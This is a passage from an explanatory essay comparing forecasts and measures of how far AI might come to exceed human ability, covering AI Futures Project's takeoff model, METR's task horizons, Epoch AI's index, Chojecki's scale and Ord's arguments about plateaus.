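The lead required for superintelligence also depends on who counts as a median professional. Stockfish's rating is about 770 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882. If the median chess professional is rated 2,500, Carlsen's lead is 382 points, and a superintelligent player must lead Carlsen by twice that, or 764 points. Stockfish's lead is just large enough. But if the median is a club player's 1,500, the required lead is 2,764 points, and Stockfish's is little more than a quarter of that. These calculations assume that ratings are normally distributed and that programs'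 ratings are comparable to people's. To limit the problem, AI Futures Project defines the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance test, if they had all trained for the task.

Forecasters also have to convert standard deviations into results. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) includes Lifland's estimate that a top AI researcher gets four times as much value from each experiment as a median one. If every further standard deviation multiplied the value by the same factor, a researcher at the superintelligent level would get 4^3 = 64 times as much as the median researcher and 16 times as much as the best. This conversion is a guess, because nobody has observed a researcher anywhere near that level.

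The unit works less well for differences in design. To place an AI on the scale, we have to imagine an unlimited number of people produced in the same way as today's, and ask what fraction of them the AI would outperform. This is reasonable for the differences in skill that already exist among people, which come largely from practice, knowledge and small variations in one kind of brain. But no human brain could read several books in seconds, however many people we sampled. An AI that could do so would outperform all of them, and the formula would give it an infinite lead.

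### From automated coding to superintelligence

In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it would within three years. The AI Futures Project's model gave 26 and 43 per cent with his settings. He raised both figures mainly because the model doesn't include the automation of hardware research, chip production or the wider economy.

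The starting point is earlier than full human-level AI, because an automated coder may still be worse than people at choosing what to research. The model has three stages:

1. AI takes over coding, so researchers can carry out experiments faster.
2. AI improves at "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and to learn from the results, until it matches the best human researcher.
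3. AI does all the research on AI software, and each improvement helps it make the next.

Progress in the third stage depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if each doubling of research speed takes less time than the previous one, meaning the ratio of the later doubling time to the earlier one is below 1. The table shows how long ten doublings would take if the first took six months.

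| Estimate | Ratio | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's earlier model for *AI 2027*, median settings | 0.7 | 1.6 years |
| Forethought, median | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| No acceleration or slowdown | 1 | 5 years |
| AI Futures Project's newer model, median settings | 1.2 | 13 years |

The Forethought figure comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and was converted with a formula that AI Futures Project gives for its earlier model. Forethought expects software progress to become about 8 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024 once AI can do the research, with a range of 2 to 32 times. It gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress then accelerates further. In the newer AI Futures model, only 38 per cent of simulations accelerate through research taste alone. That model's forecasts are faster than the last row suggests because they also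 include growth in computing and further automation of coding.

Small changes in these settings have large effects. With Kokotajlo's settings of April 2026, going from an automated coder to superintelligence takes one year. Lifland told a reader of AI Futures Project that replacing one setting, the rate at which AI's research taste improves, with his own increases this to 1.75 years. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on this question than on when coding will be automated, and in December 2025 he didn't expect much new evidence within a year.

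In August 2026, AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so they are not predictions of what will happen if governments or companies slow AI down. The same update began accounting for the time it takes to train a new model before developers can benefit from better software. This made the forecast pace of progress somewhat slower, as one would expect from Ord's argument about generation times.

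*AI 2027* gives a similar figure in the form of a story. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario takes about a year to go from automated coding to superintelligence, which he describes there as being much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. He says changing the takeoff speed would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes to the story after working on the detailed forecasts. AI Futures Project estimates that real progress has been 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. This is some evidence for the scenario's account of the years before automated coding, but it doesn't test the account of what follows.

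These forecasts do not estimate the final size of the gap. Superintelligence is a threshold in the model, and AI continues to improve beyond it until it approaches the "limits of intelligence". AI Futures Project says these limits usually have little effect on the time needed to reach the threshold, so a forecaster could set them much higher or somewhat lower without changing the forecast dates much.

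### Thresholds based on groups of experts

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that can outdo ten years' work by tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology in about a tenth of the time. This definition is not a forecast that anyone will build such a system. A system could get most of the way to this standard through speed and copying, since they allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. If 20,000 copies of an expert-level system each worked ten times as fast as a person, they could do the experts' ten years of work in one year, provided that they coordinated as well as the experts and didn't have to wait for experiments. They would then need only slightly better results to outperform the group. By contrast, AI Futures Project's definition requires a system to exceed the best individual in quality, so 20,000 fast copies of an ordinary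 expert would not qualify.

The DeepMind report also extrapolates how many copies of an AI system might be available. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for ten years, it would increase by a factor of 10^10. Developers could then run 10 billion instances for each one they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. This calculation assumes that they use the growth to run more copies of the same system, and the increase comes entirely from scale and more efficient software.

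Another approach is to measure systems directly against expert teams. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes ten axes, including planning, memory, coordination and economic output. For each axis, a raw result r becomes a score

x = (r − L) / (U − L),

where L is a strong baseline and U a target, such as the performance of an expert team. Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 1 count as 1.

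Suppose the baseline solves 30 of 100 problems and the expert team solves 80. A system that solves 55 scores 0.5. A system that solves 80 scores 1, and so does one that solves all 100, because scores are capped at 1. The axis can show that a system has caught up with the experts but not how far ahead it is. Without the cap, the system that solved all 100 would score 1.4, although this figure would still depend on how difficult the problems are.

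Chojecki combines the axes with a weighted geometric mean, which penalises uneven abilities. With equal weights, a system that scores 1 on nine axes and 0.1 on the tenth gets 0.79, compared with an ordinary average of 0.91. He also estimates the uncertainty in each score by repeatedly resampling the tasks. He can then express a lead over an expert group as a statistical margin, but this margin measures certainty as well as size. If a system solves 71 per cent of 100,000 tasks and an expert team solves 70 per cent, the difference is almost five standard errors, so the system is almost certainly better, but only by one percentage point. A standard error depends on the number of tasks, unlike the standard deviations in AI Futures Project's unit, which describe differences between people.

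The scale also measures self-improvement, defined as the growth in capability per unit of resources that the system itself decides to use. Chojecki proves that a system at the third level will eventually become superintelligent if certain conditions hold, including fast enough self-improvement. The proof can't show whether a real system will meet those conditions.

### What current trends can measure

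METR's task horizon is the best-known trend in AI ability. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A working year has about 2,000 hours, and

16 × 2^7 = 2,048,

so seven more doublings would bring the horizon to a working year. Kokotajlo estimated in AI Futures Project's April update that the horizon doubles every four months. At that rate, seven doublings take 28 months, which leads to July 2028 if one counts from the model's evaluation in March 2026. With Lifland's estimate of 4.5 months, the date is late 2028. With the 5.5 months that both had used earlier, it is May 2029.

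These dates apply to tasks that a model completes half the time. For an automated coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland use the shorter horizon at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but they disagree about how long that horizon must be. Kokotajlo estimates one year, while Lifland estimates 125 years, according to his reply on AI Futures Project, so they can interpret the same data very differently.

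In December 2025, Kokotajlo had other concerns about the measure. The people who set the human times for longer tasks tended to be more skilled, and METR's curve-fitting method can occasionally give a model a shorter horizon when it improves at some tasks. He also worried that METR would have to stop measuring the trend by 2027, since longer tasks cost more to create and to test on people. The warning about measurements above 16 hours came less than five months later.

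Even a perfect measurement of task length would not show how superior a system is. A horizon of one year doesn't mean that the model does a year's work better or faster than a person. If a system were slightly better than people at tasks of every length, hiring a person would never be the better choice, and AI Futures Project argues that the system's horizon would then be infinite. A vastly better system would also have an infinite horizon, so the measure can't distinguish between systems that are better than people at every length.

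The August update from AI Futures Project gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that it will reach 20 when coding is fully automated. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months.

On this estimate, the speed advantage in coding would already be about 20-fold when human coders became unnecessary. But today's uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic found an average uplift of 4. At the same rate, reaching 20 would take 33 months from an uplift of 1.2 and 13 months from an uplift of 4.

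Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. AI Futures Project used a value of 161 for the best models in August 2026 and a growth rate of 15 points a year. Epoch AI has since given GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, compared with about 126 for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. At 15 points a year, another increase of that size, about 41 points, would take less than three years.

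That would be a big improvement, but the index has no natural zero or fixed human level from which to measure a gap. One point also doesn't represent the same gain on every task. AI Futures Project reports that the annual revenue of the leading AI company has grown tenfold for every 15 points. Revenue measures how much customers pay, which depends on prices and on how much computing the company uses to serve them, as well as on capability.

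### Slowing, plateaus and rapid growth

Rapid growth now is compatible with either a small or a very large gap later. Ord uses an equation for growth that eventually levels off. If A is a system's capability, k the initial rate of growth and K the final level, the speed of improvement is

kA × (1 − A/K).

If A is 1 today and the ceiling K is 100, capability grows at 99 per cent of the rate it would have without a ceiling. If K is instead 10,000, it grows at 99.99 per cent of that rate. The second ceiling is a hundred times as high as the first, but no available measurement of AI progress could detect the difference in growth rates. The slowdown would become obvious only when the system was much closer to its final level.

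Ord notes that a model of faster-than-exponential growth will probably stop matching reality sooner than an exponential model would, but not necessarily at a lower level. AI might improve by many orders of magnitude in a short time and then level off. The gap could therefore be large even if progress plateaus, and forecasting its size requires estimating the level of the plateau.

He also points out that several models of an "intelligence explosion" measure something else. They multiply the amount of computing, C, by the efficiency of AI software, A, to get the amount of AI labour:

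L = C × A.

If A doubles, developers can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, but each one is only as capable as before. Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He considers such models something of a lower bound, because developers could also make the AI more intelligent. But these models can't predict a gap between humans and AI in the quality of their ideas.

In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work, Ord wrote that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Kokotajlo also thought in December 2025 that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He attributed part of the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning, which developers had scaled up from a low level and could not keep expanding at the same rate. Over the next three months, coding progressed faster than he and Lifland had expected, and AI Futures Project moved its forecast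 dates about a year and a half earlier. One quarter's results can't refute a forecast for the next two years, but the revision shows how sensitive these dates are to recent data.

Genewein and colleagues think current methods may reach their "natural" limits by the end of the decade, but that progress may equally continue without major obstacles, with effective compute growing about 1,000-fold. They cite the International AI Safety Report, which found that performance had improved faster in recent years and that many benchmarks had become saturated, meaning that models were close to the maximum score. A model can keep improving after its scores level off, so saturation makes the size of any lead harder to measure. Genewein and colleagues recommend keeping several quantitative models and revising them often, because small errors in a growth rate lead to enormous errors after a few years.

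LeCun's forecast depends most clearly on how AI systems are designed. In an interview with Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. On this view, more text and computing would not give AI a general lead over people until developers found a different architecture. Even if he is right, the eventual gap could still be large, because he objects to one method and doesn't set a limit on what another could achieve.

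Most of the other forecasts don't separate design from learning:

| Forecast or measure | Role of design | Role of learning |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Better algorithms raise effective compute | Data improve in step with algorithms, by assumption |
| Forethought's software forecast | Better software drives growth | Not modelled separately |
| Genewein and colleagues | Speed, copying and memory widen the gap | Copies share experience, but human data may limit new concepts |
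| Chojecki | No separate role: scores depend on results | Self-revision is one of the ten axes |
| METR's horizon and Epoch AI's index | None: they record only results | None |
| Ord | The type of algorithm may set a ceiling | Scarce data may set a ceiling |
| LeCun | Decisive: language models have the wrong design | More text can't make up for the design |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Not part of the question | Not part of the question |

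In AI Futures Project's model, better design and greater scale both increase effective compute. Research taste improves as effective compute grows, whether the AI chooses better experiments because of its architecture or because it has learned from more of them. Lifland adjusts for the possibility that a shortage of data will slow progress, but he does this by judgement, outside the model. His forecast would therefore be the same whether design or learning mattered more, as long as research taste improved at the rate he assumes.
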